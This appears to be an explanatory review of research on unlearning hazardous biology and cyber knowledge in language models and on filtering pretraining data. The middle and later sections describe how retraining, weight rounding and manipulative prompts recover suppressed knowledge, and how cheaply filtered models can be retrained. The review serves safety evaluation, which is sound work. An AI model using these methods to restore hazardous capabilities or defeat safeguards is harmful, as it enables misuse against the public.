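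*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) is mainly about altering traces to protect a teacher model, but it includes a similar comparison in mathematics. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues trained three small student models either on a teacher's full solutions or on its final answers alone. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Student | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, full traces | MATH, answers only | MATH, full traces |
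|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 4.2 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 5.2 | 57.7 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 6.1 | 74.9 | 10.4 | 44.2 |

Training on traces made a very large difference on school mathematics. But a student that trains on bare answers also learns to answer without writing any steps, so it can't work through problems on the test. The web student that trained without reasoning has the same handicap. Both comparisons therefore mix what a student learns from the content of a trace with elicitation, the gain from getting into the habit of writing one. Researchers could separate these effects by letting every student write out its reasoning during the test. The mathematics comparison also omits the students' scores before training, so readers can't tell whether training on answers helped a little or did harm.

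The table offers a better clue, because the Qwen model finished well ahead of a Llama model twice its size even though all three students had the same teacher. Differences between the students before this training clearly mattered a lot. The Qwen student may have seen more mathematics in pretraining, as the elicitation view would suggest. The teacher was also built on a Qwen model, so its way of writing may simply have suited another Qwen model.

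The web study provides some evidence for teaching. With 285 examples, the student reached 32.0 percent, one point above where it began. It reached 37.0 percent with 715 examples and 40.2 percent with 1,430. This improvement was gradual, whereas one demonstration was often enough in the password experiments. The result also dropped to 37.0 percent when Lù and Reddy added the 677 attempts that had failed their quality check. A student that only needed a reminder of how to lay out its reasoning should have been less sensitive to whether the attempts succeeded.

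On the other hand, the student improved from 33.3 to 51.5 percent on business software that was not in its training. Lù and Reddy think it had learned general skills, such as filling in forms and reading tables, that apply to many sites. The training could equally have made it better at using skills it already had. Improvement on unseen software rules out simple memorisation of the training sites but is compatible with both explanations.

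### When the teacher is too far ahead

Full traces barely helped the smallest Llama student on competition mathematics, where it scored 8.2 percent with them and 6.5 percent without. A correct solution is useful only if the student can follow it. A strong teacher may skip a step that is easy for it, leaving a weak student to predict a conclusion it cannot derive. The student can learn to imitate the form of the argument without being able to produce a new one.

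Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, measured this before any distillation. They gave student models the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of a verified solution and recorded how often each student finished it correctly. Across 1,000 solutions, the average success rate was 71.0 percent for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5 percent for one with 1.7 billion, and 91.9 percent for one with 4 billion. On the solutions where the smallest student did worst, it finished fewer than half correctly, while the largest finished about 85 percent.

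This test measures whether a student model can use a solution it is given, which is not quite the same as learning from one. Still, Li, Guo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which small models struggled with traces from stronger reasoners and the largest model was not always the best teacher.

Lù and Reddy saw something similar with web tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the main test, but an eight-billion-parameter student trained on its examples scored only 27.0 percent, compared with 36.2 percent when the older model was the teacher. In this case the newer model had also done worse on the practice tasks that supplied the training examples, so those examples weren't necessarily too advanced for the student. Either way, a teacher's score on the main test is an unreliable guide to how well its students will learn.

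The student model's size also limited the benefit. A student with two billion parameters improved from 3.1 to 9.2 percent on the main web test but scored zero on a set of long business tasks both before and after training. A larger model may still gain a skill from the same expert traces that failed to teach it to a small model.

### A field the model has never seen

The two hypotheses differ most clearly for a model that reads and reasons well but has never encountered the facts of a particular field. If fine-tuning only brings out skills the model already has, a few hundred expert solutions should improve the form of its answers and little else. The model might learn facts mentioned in the solutions, but its score should barely change on questions that depend on other facts. If fine-tuning can teach a field from a modest number of examples, the score on those questions should rise too,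 and with enough examples the model should catch up with one that saw the field in pretraining.

The difference could be large. Suppose a field consists of 1,000 equally important facts, and each test question requires three of them, chosen at random. If a model knows only the 400 facts mentioned in a set of expert solutions, the chance that it knows all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. Doubling the coverage to 800 facts would make the chance eight times as high, or 51.2 percent. A model that already knew all 1,000 facts could benefit from the first few solutions.

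Real fields rely on some facts more than others. If most practical problems depend on the same 50 facts, a small set of solutions could cover nearly all of those facts, and experts would tend to write about them. A model might also work out some missing facts from neighbouring subjects. In such a field, a small training set could teach a useful skill even though fine-tuning is generally a poor way to teach facts.

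Existing results from harmless fields only partly test these predictions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to adapt a seven-billion-parameter model without pretraining, and it scored at most 1.1 percent on school mathematics, compared with 67.6 percent after pretraining. But the model without pretraining lacked language as well as mathematics, so it couldn't understand the examples. Raghavendra and colleagues found that models can acquire new knowledge after pretraining, which counts against the strictest version of the elicitation view but doesn't establish that a few examples are enough.

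Comparing filtered and unfiltered models is a fairer test. Researchers can train both on the same expert solutions, then test them on questions that the solutions don't answer. If the filtered model matches the unfiltered one after a modest number of examples, the training has taught it the field.

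## Does unlearning remove hazardous knowledge?

Unlearning is meant to remove a trained model's knowledge of a subject, leaving it as if it had never been trained on that subject. It takes far less compute than repeating pretraining without the hazardous material, and if it really deleted the knowledge, there would be nothing for later fine-tuning to recover. Tests since 2024 have mostly found that the knowledge is still in the weights.

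### What unlearning changes in a model

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a text less probable. Used alone, it can ruin the rest of the model, so a common variant called gradient difference adds a term that protects other text:

loss = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

A larger α protects general abilities better but weakens the unlearning.

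Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP test, targeted activations instead, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Their method, CUT, minimises this sum:

loss = ‖new activations on hazardous text − (old activations + c·h)‖² + α × ‖new activations on ordinary text − old activations‖²

Here h is a direction that represents being a novice in the subject, and c sets how far the method pushes in that direction. The method moves the model's processing of hazardous text towards a novice's and keeps its other processing the same. Later studies mostly test RMU, a method from the same researchers that also disturbs activations on hazardous text.

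Both formulas reward a change in how the model handles certain text, whether or not the model loses any facts. Training could overwrite the weights that store a fact, or it could leave them intact and keep the model from retrieving the fact when asked. Either way, the model would score near chance on WMDP, much as the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues scored badly on tasks they could do well.

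A precise definition of removal comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. If unlearning had removed it, the weights would look the same, apart from random variation in training, in a world where the answer was 1949. With θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer, the condition is:

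I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Mutual information measures how much knowing a model's weights reduces uncertainty about a fact. Researchers can't change historical facts to see how the weights would differ, so they estimate it by trying to extract answers from the model. If they recover the right answer to 90 percent of questions with two equally likely answers, the weights must hold, on average, at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to settle each question. Such a result proves that unlearning only suppressed those facts. A result no better than a coin toss doesn't prove that the facts were erased, because the extraction attempt may have been too weak.

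### The first WMDP results

Li and colleagues applied CUT to two models in March 2024. The table gives scores in percent. The general knowledge column shows the average score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the last two columns show scores on MMLU subjects close to the removed material.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | General knowledge | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
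| 7 billion parameters, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 52.4 | 63.0 |
| 7 billion parameters, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| 34 billion parameters, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 84.0 |
| 34 billion parameters, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 27.7 | 46.0 |

Li and colleagues' unlearning method brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to guessing and did little damage to general knowledge, a much better result than they got with three older methods. But the models also lost knowledge of introductory virology, which medical students need. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

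Two tests gave some evidence that the unlearning method CUT did more than mask hazardous knowledge. A probe, which is a simple classifier, was trained to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations and did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that quickly got answers from the original 34-billion-parameter model produced gibberish from the unlearned one, although this test used only one question from each subject.

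The probe result is weak evidence that CUT removes hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes also fail on RMU models, yet other researchers have extracted hazardous information from those models with manipulative prompts. A probe reads activations, and both CUT and RMU work by disturbing activations, so a probe can fail even if the weights still hold the knowledge.

In the more informative experiment, reported in an appendix, Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model further and found that its performance on the WMDP cyber questions recovered. They concluded that CUT does not reduce the risk from open-weight models. The experiment covered only one model and one subject, and the paper describes the training text in two inconsistent ways. If one of those descriptions is correct, the training could have taught the model the material again.

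They proposed unlearning mainly for models that a company keeps on its own servers. If a customer fine-tunes such a model through the company's interface, the company can run unlearning afterwards, before anyone uses the result. It can't do this when users download a model and fine-tune it themselves.

### Recovering facts that the training left out

Further training might restore an unlearned model's answers simply by reteaching the material. To address this, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models on related text that did not contain the answers. Two of their tests used harmless material. In one, they made a model unlearn the Harry Potter series and asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The model answered "Emily", but after further training on text that never mentioned Hermione Granger, it gave her name. The other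 test concerned the books of invented authors. In both, the missing names came back more than 70 percent of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone further.

They also removed the answer options from WMDP questions and had another model grade the replies. In a published example, the grade fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after further training. But the grade measured how relevant the reply was to the question, and the unlearned model had been writing near-gibberish, so a model that recovered its fluency but none of its knowledge would also have scored better. The recovered names are stronger evidence because they can be checked for correctness.

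In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues also measured accuracy after a small amount of further training. Deeb and Roger count that study among those in which unlearning failed against methods that could not have worked if the information had been removed.

Studies of this kind often measure how quickly knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable baseline for "quickly". If a model recovers a subject after a hundred examples, nobody knows how many examples a model without that knowledge would have needed. Using very few examples reduces the risk of reteaching the subject, but it also makes the test weak.

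Their own design avoids this trade-off by letting researchers train as much as they like without giving away the test answers. They collect unrelated facts, such as the years of unconnected events, and make a model unlearn all of them. They then train it on most of the facts and test it only on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so this training can undo a general habit of withholding such facts but can't supply the held-out ones. If the model recovers those, its weights must still have contained them.

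They ran the test on dates of twentieth-century events, on general-knowledge questions and on a cleaned version of WMDP. The cleaning was necessary because some WMDP questions rely on the same information and others test skills. They compared RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5 percent of its accuracy elsewhere. Their measure was:

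recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after further training ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same training

Every method gave back at least 88 percent.

The 88 percent recovery rate slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 65 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 57 percent. The model would then have recovered 80 percent of the gap between the guessing level of 25 percent and its original score. Deeb and Roger also reported the best of several training runs, chosen by their scores on the held-out facts, which raises the result a little, but neither issue changes the conclusion.

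The researchers tested the method on a model that lacked the facts and on one that still had them, using invented people and randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2 percent on the held-out ones after training on the others, so the training taught it almost nothing about them. To make a model that certainly still contained the facts, the researchers taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 percent, and then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Its score on those fell to 35 percent, and further training raised it to 83 percent. However, the test on a model that had never seen the facts covered only the birthdays. For WMDP, the claim that the questions are unrelated depends on how well the researchers cleaned them.

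The one real success for unlearning also involved the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on them and then unlearned them in the usual way, most of the facts could still be recovered after RMU, but the recovery rates for the other two methods were below 35 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent if the original model's score was near perfect, so those two methods had left little of the knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. Many unlearning benchmarks teach a model invented facts and then remove them, so they may exaggerate how well unlearning would work on virology that a model learned in pretraining.

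The design has two limits. First, an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model. Training on some facts might then not recover the others, so a low recovery rate would not prove that they were gone. Second, the design can't test skills, because nobody can divide the ability to write code into unrelated parts, and the same is probably true of the ability to diagnose a failed experiment. The best evidence on unlearning therefore concerns facts, although practical skill may matter more for misuse.

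People often compress models by rounding their weights, so that they run on cheaper hardware. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, cite findings that this rounding, which involves no training, can also partly undo unlearning. Rounding can't add facts to a model, so any knowledge it brings back was still there after unlearning.

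### Eleven methods compared

By September 2026 there were many more methods to test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied twelve of them to WMDP biology and cybersecurity, then gave eleven of the resulting models the same modest amount of further training. The table shows the eight methods that noticeably changed an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Before unlearning, that model scored 69.8 percent on WMDP biology and 65.7 percent on general knowledge. The last column applies the gap-recovered formula to biology, with the original model as the reference.

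| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after further training | General knowledge after unlearning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 61.4 | 97% |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 99% |
| SimNPO | 50.2 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 99% |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 98% |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 27.2 | 24.0 | 6% |
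| LoKU | 23.4 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 3% |

For all five unlearning methods that left the model usable, fine-tuning brought the score back to within about a point of the original. Scores therefore rose most for the methods that had lowered them most. Adaptive-RMU had cut the biology score by 42.9 points, and fine-tuning restored 41.8 of them, while DPO had cut it by only 5.7 points, all of which came back. RMU's effect was also reversed on other models. On each of the three models where RMU had substantially lowered the scores, fine-tuning recovered about 99 percent of the loss, averaged over biology and cybersecurity.

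The other three methods in the comparison hardly changed this model, so the resulting models are a useful control. The same further training raised their biology scores by at most 0.7 points. The training text came from the removed subject, so a model could in principle have learned some answers from it. But models with their knowledge intact learned almost nothing from it, so the RMU model is unlikely to have gained 36 points by learning new answers.

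Adaptive-RMU had also lowered the model's score on neighbouring computer-security questions from 75 to 30 percent, and further training restored it to 75. Some of the gain on hazardous questions may therefore come from the model regaining general competence in the field. This evidence is rough, because the neighbouring scores move in steps of five points, which implies about 20 questions. A general recovery also wouldn't support the claim that unlearning erased the knowledge, since restoring the model's access to a subject would achieve little if the facts were gone.

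Gradient ascent, gradient difference and LoKU seem to resist further training, but they also reduced the model's accuracy on general knowledge to the level of guessing. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute this apparent resistance to the collapse of the model. An evaluator who looked only at the hazardous questions would have ranked these three methods first, both before and after retraining.

Even a collapsed model may still contain the facts. On a different model, gradient ascent again reduced accuracy on general knowledge to the level of guessing, but further training then closed about 55 percent of the gap on hazardous questions. Similarly, when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on other subjects fell to 25 percent, retraining still brought back most of the dates. Deeb and Roger trained more and searched for good settings, whereas Ataee and Triantafillou used one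 modest setting throughout and expect that a stronger attempt would recover more.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) had already found the same pattern with six unlearning methods, which tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model too much.

Ataee and Triantafillou also examined what unlearning does to the weights. For each weight θᵢ they calculated a sensitivity, which is large if small changes to that weight strongly affect how well the model predicts a given text:

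sensitivity of θᵢ = average of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

They then measured how much unlearning changed these sensitivities. A precise method would change them a lot for hazardous text and very little for harmless text in the same field. RMU came closest on the Llama model, but it changed them by 7.1 percent for hazardous text and 6.0 percent for harmless text. DPO changed them more than twice as much for harmless text as for hazardous text. This may explain why unlearning keeps damaging models' knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security.

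A large change in the weights does not show that unlearning deleted the knowledge. Among the eleven models, those whose weights changed more for hazardous text tended to recover more of their scores (rank correlation 0.65). Ataee and Triantafillou caution that such a change could reflect removal, suppression or a different route to the same knowledge.

These findings may not carry over to the largest open-weight models. The biggest model in the comparison had 32 billion parameters, and most methods failed to lower its scores on hazardous knowledge. NPO, for example, made the model far worse at predicting the hazardous text but left its biology score at 83 percent. Either a model can lose the wording of a text and keep the facts, or one of the two measurements was faulty.

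### Methods meant to last

Some newer unlearning methods are designed to resist fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text. They fine-tuned the treated model with a wider range of training settings than usual and reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. Claims that removal is durable should therefore be judged by how thoroughly people have tried to reverse it.

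Turani and colleagues' GUARD-IT instead leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small separate program compares each question with a list of topics to forget and, if one matches, rotates the model's activations away from the direction associated with that topic. The researchers tested it mainly on fictional authors, comparing its answers with those of a model that had never seen the material. When 1 percent of these authors had to be forgotten, a statistical test found no detectable difference between the two sets of answers for the smaller models tested (p-values of 0.77 and 0.92, with 0.05 as the threshold for detection). At 5 percent, the test detected a difference for the smallest model. GUARD-IT also withstood compression, ten successive requests to forget something and seven families of manipulative prompts.

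That durability is useful to a company that runs its own model, but it offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without the extra program. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the content stays in the weights and that they designed the method for closed models. Their result also shows why tests of a model's answers can't establish whether knowledge has been erased. In some cases, a model using GUARD-IT answered like one that had never seen the material, even though its weights still held all of it.

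Distillation could, in principle, remove knowledge that unlearning only suppresses. A developer would first make a model unlearn a subject, then use it as the teacher for a student model that starts from random weights and trains on the teacher's outputs. A fact that the teacher stores but never expresses would add nothing to the student's training, so the student would have no hidden copy for fine-tuning to recover.

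Distillation removes hazardous knowledge only as well as the teacher's unlearning suppressed it. The 34-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues unlearned still scored about six points above guessing in biology, and some of that remaining knowledge could pass to a student. The student would also lack the ordinary virology that the teacher lost. Cost is a bigger difficulty, because a student trained from scratch must learn language, mathematics and everything else again, and avoiding that expense was the main attraction of unlearning. Starting from a partly scrambled copy of the teacher would be cheaper, but might leave some of the suppressed facts in place.

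Deeb and Roger's test would be a good way to check such a student. Researchers could train it on some of the removed facts, test it on other, unrelated ones, and compare it with a model whose pretraining data did not cover the subject. If neither improved on the held-out facts, that would be good evidence that distillation had not transferred them. The student would then have about as little of the removed knowledge as a model pretrained on filtered data, and anyone with suitable text could still try to train it on the subject.

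## Does leaving material out of pretraining last longer?

Unlearning can hide a whole set of facts behind a single obstacle. Retraining on some of those facts can remove the obstacle and bring back the rest, which is how Deeb and Roger recovered the facts they had held out. A model that was never trained on a subject has no hidden facts to recover, so whoever retrains it has to supply them. Afterwards, the model can answer only from the new text or from what it can infer from the rest of its training.

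Suppose we test two models on 2,000 four-option questions about unrelated facts, after retraining both on text that answers 500 of them. A model with suppressed knowledge might return to nearly full marks, because the retraining removes the suppression that affected all its answers. A model whose pretraining data was filtered would answer those 500 correctly and get about 375 of the other 1,500 right by guessing, for a score of 44 percent, and would need training on more text to score higher.

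In practice, filters miss some documents, and a model that has read ordinary biology can infer part of what the filter removed. A filtered model should still take more retraining to recover the hazardous skill than a suppressed one, but this argument isn't enough to estimate how much more. To measure the difference, researchers have to train models from scratch with and without the material, then try to restore the missing material through further training.

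### Language models that never read the material

*Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in 2025 and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, did this with language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the main training text and 9 percent of the higher-quality text used at the end of training. A looser filter sent the flagged documents from that last stage to a second program, which assessed them in context and kept nearly half. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

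A filter that removes one document in twelve must remove a lot of harmless science. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and they still found no drop in performance on 53 non-biology subjects of the MMLU exam or on tests of reading and common sense. They caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss. The models were also weak by current standards, because the researchers trained them only enough to answer half the WMDP biology questions correctly.

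That score needed checking, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent on WMDP biology. O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions. The first kept 868 questions after dropping those that other models could answer from the options alone. The second had 1,076 questions and compared the probability the model gave each answer separately, without showing it the options together. On the second version, the filtered models scored at the level of guessing. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as a model treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Before any retraining, filtering was about as good as the best alternative.

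The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models on biology papers related to the removed subject. The training ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than in any comparable study they could find. The more than tenfold advantage of filtering pretraining data over post-training safeguards comes from this test.

Researchers describe the end of that run differently. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resist up to 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues cite the same result as showing that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance. The first description suggests that the resistance still held when the experiment stopped, and the second suggests that the performance had returned by then. Stephen Casper, one of the first paper's two lead authors, went further in the University of Oxford's announcement, saying that the model had "no basis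 for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, because a filtered model can still learn, and the run used only 305 million tokens, about 0.06 percent of the amount used in pretraining.

However, a higher score after retraining may overstate what a model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training text to make the models even more resistant. This didn't help much, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazard tests. False text shouldn't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. Retraining on real papers could have the same effect.

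All the retraining in this study used ordinary scientific text, not expert solutions or reasoning traces, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred worked examples could teach the filtered models the field.

Filtering doesn't always have such a large effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch. The models' accuracy above guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent, with useful abilities intact. On a four-option test, that would take a model from, say, 55 percent to 45, leaving it with two-thirds of its advantage over guessing before anyone retrains it.

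### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use facts supplied in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Although their pretraining had left out the subject, the filtered models had still learned to read, and they did well when the prompt included the abstract.

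Circuit breaking, by contrast, made models resist giving the right answer even when it was in the prompt, but retraining quickly undid this resistance. Using both safeguards together therefore protected against more kinds of attack than using either alone. However, no model withstood retraining and text supplied in the prompt at the same time.

The test is easy because each answer is in a single paragraph. Solving a real laboratory problem may require finding five papers, noticing that two of them disagree and deciding which one applies. A model that can find an answer in an abstract may be poor at that, especially if it lacks the background to judge what it reads. It is an open question how far a library of documents makes up for missing background, and it probably depends on the model's general capability.

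The same weakness can be useful to a company that hosts its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give a filtered model access to a specialist database when a trusted user asks, and withhold the database from everyone else. The company loses this control once the weights are public, because anyone can then supply the documents.

### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is crude. A news story about a drought may contain one sentence about an infection, and a document-level filter has to keep or drop the whole story. Even fragments can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. They trained a small classifier to label individual tokens as medical or not, and filtered out the medical ones.

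Token filtering was tested in two forms. In the first, the model saw the medical tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. In the second, a blank placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more of the model's knowledge of biology than dropping whole documents did.

To express the effect of filtering, Rathi and Radford ask how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

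compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to do as well on the removed subject

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with the placeholder method. The second figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the trend continuing below the smallest model. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If training compute grew with the square of model size, as it does when the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, the smallest model used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown is well outside that range.

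Tests that don't depend on this calculation support the same conclusion. The largest models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams, and a judge model rated their free-text answers to health questions at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects stayed about the same.

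Rathi and Radford then retrained their models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they used RMU, one of the unlearning methods that further training easily reverses. The table shows the results for the largest models.

| Safeguard | Retraining needed, with RMU as 1 |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 1.5 |
| Filtering tokens, which the model still reads | 3 |
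| Filtering tokens, with a placeholder instead | 13 |

The second row is surprising because document filtering barely beats unlearning, while the document-filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study were more than ten times as durable as the post-training alternatives. The studies differ in subject, model size, rival method and measure, any of which could explain the gap. Another likely cause is the filters, since O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed material against false alarms.

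When they deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can compensate for missed material, but it also removes useful text. They worry that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through, in which case filtering would stop improving with scale and start to get worse. Their filter also targets text about a subject, which may not be the text that most helps a model learn a practical skill.

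A common objection to filtering is that a model has to recognise a hazardous question to refuse it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The placeholder model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

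### Protein and genome models

The October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues seems to contradict all this, but it concerns protein language models. Their tokens are amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and they learn by predicting hidden ones. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a change to a protein will affect it, but the models can't explain a method or troubleshoot an experiment.

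The team trained ESM-2 models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. They tested four data filters, from one that removed only proteins of viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Filtering hardly changed predictions on non-viral proteins but made predictions on viral proteins worse, and the decline was greater in larger models.

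The scaling result is clearest for predicting the effects of changes to a protein. The researchers scored each model by how well its ranking of the changes correlated with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, this correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model. For models pretrained without any viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, or 36 percent as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones.

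The damage was concentrated in one family of viruses, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the largest model's loss in ability to predict viral sequences. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about changes had got worse. The unfiltered models had been best at that family. Filtering can't remove an ability that a model would never have had, and ESM-2 models are worse at viral proteins than other protein models.

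The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences until they matched their unfiltered counterparts. The table shows how much compute this took for sequence prediction, in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). Each figure is a range because the researchers checked progress only at intervals. They calculated the cost for the largest model using a rate of $4 an hour for a high-end chip, and the other two costs are based on the same rate.

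| Parameters | Computing (exaFLOPs) | Cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 47–79 |

Restoring predictions about changes to proteins was cheaper still, at about 16 to 23 dollars for the largest model.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the computing required could become a substantial obstacle to retraining much larger models. The table only partly supports this. The largest model takes 4.1 times as much computing per token as the middle one, so retraining it on the same number of tokens would take about 17 to 19 exaFLOPs, which is within the measured range. The whole increase between these two sizes may therefore come from the extra computing per token, with no increase in the data needed.

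This may also help explain why studies disagree about whether larger models need more or less retraining as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that they need less, but gave larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount and found that larger ones need more. Suppose a model thirty times the size needs ten times as many retraining tokens. The share falls by two-thirds if its pretraining text also grew thirtyfold, but rises tenfold if the text stayed the same. The two findings could therefore describe similar behaviour, although the studies used different kinds of model, which may also matter.

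Some of the lost ability came back even without viral data. When the team trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09. Most of the gain probably came from learning the task, which helped both models. O'Brien and colleagues saw no such effect when they trained filtered language models on general encyclopedia text unrelated to the tested subject.

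The protein results are limited in several ways. The team trained one model of each kind, so chance could explain some differences between sizes, and they don't know whether other families of models would behave the same way. They stopped training earlier than the original ESM-2 developers did, and the effect of filtering was still growing at that point. They tried only one form of retraining and think attacks that need fewer resources may exist. No established method converts the models' scores into estimates of biological risk.

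Genome models, which read DNA, are a third case. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson raise the same concern about filtered genome models such as Evo 2, which anyone can download and modify. The AI company Scale, which worked with them on a set of tests called BioRiskEval, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it. Since the models never saw the excluded sequences, they more likely learned patterns from permitted sequences that also apply to the excluded ones. The protein study fits this explanation. When the researchers used the largest model's internal activity to predict which parts of a viral protein touch each other, filtering lowered performance by only 2.8 percentage points.

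### How filtering can be both resistant and cheap to undo

A safeguard that resists attack better than others may still be cheap to defeat, because cheapness depends on what an attacker can afford. *Deep Ignorance* reports that four retraining runs, some lighter than others, took about 17 hours on two chips. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single full run takes close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

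At that rate, each step costs half a cent. An attacker would spend about $1.50 to break post-training safeguards that fail within 300 steps, and $50 to overcome pretraining filtering that lasts 10,000 steps. Filtering is more than thirty times as resistant in this comparison, but almost anyone could still afford to overcome it.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Protein study, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Language | Protein sequence |
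| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Retraining tokens | 305 million | Up to 1.4 billion |
| Share of pretraining | 0.06% | Up to 0.4% |
| Computing cost | About $50 | $47–79 |

The token counts aren't directly comparable, because a word fragment and an amino acid carry different amounts of information. Even so, filtering took no less training to reverse in Maiwald and colleagues' study, which reached a discouraging conclusion, than in O'Brien and colleagues' study, which reached an encouraging one. Maiwald and colleagues judged their result against a small research budget, while O'Brien and colleagues judged theirs against circuit breaking.

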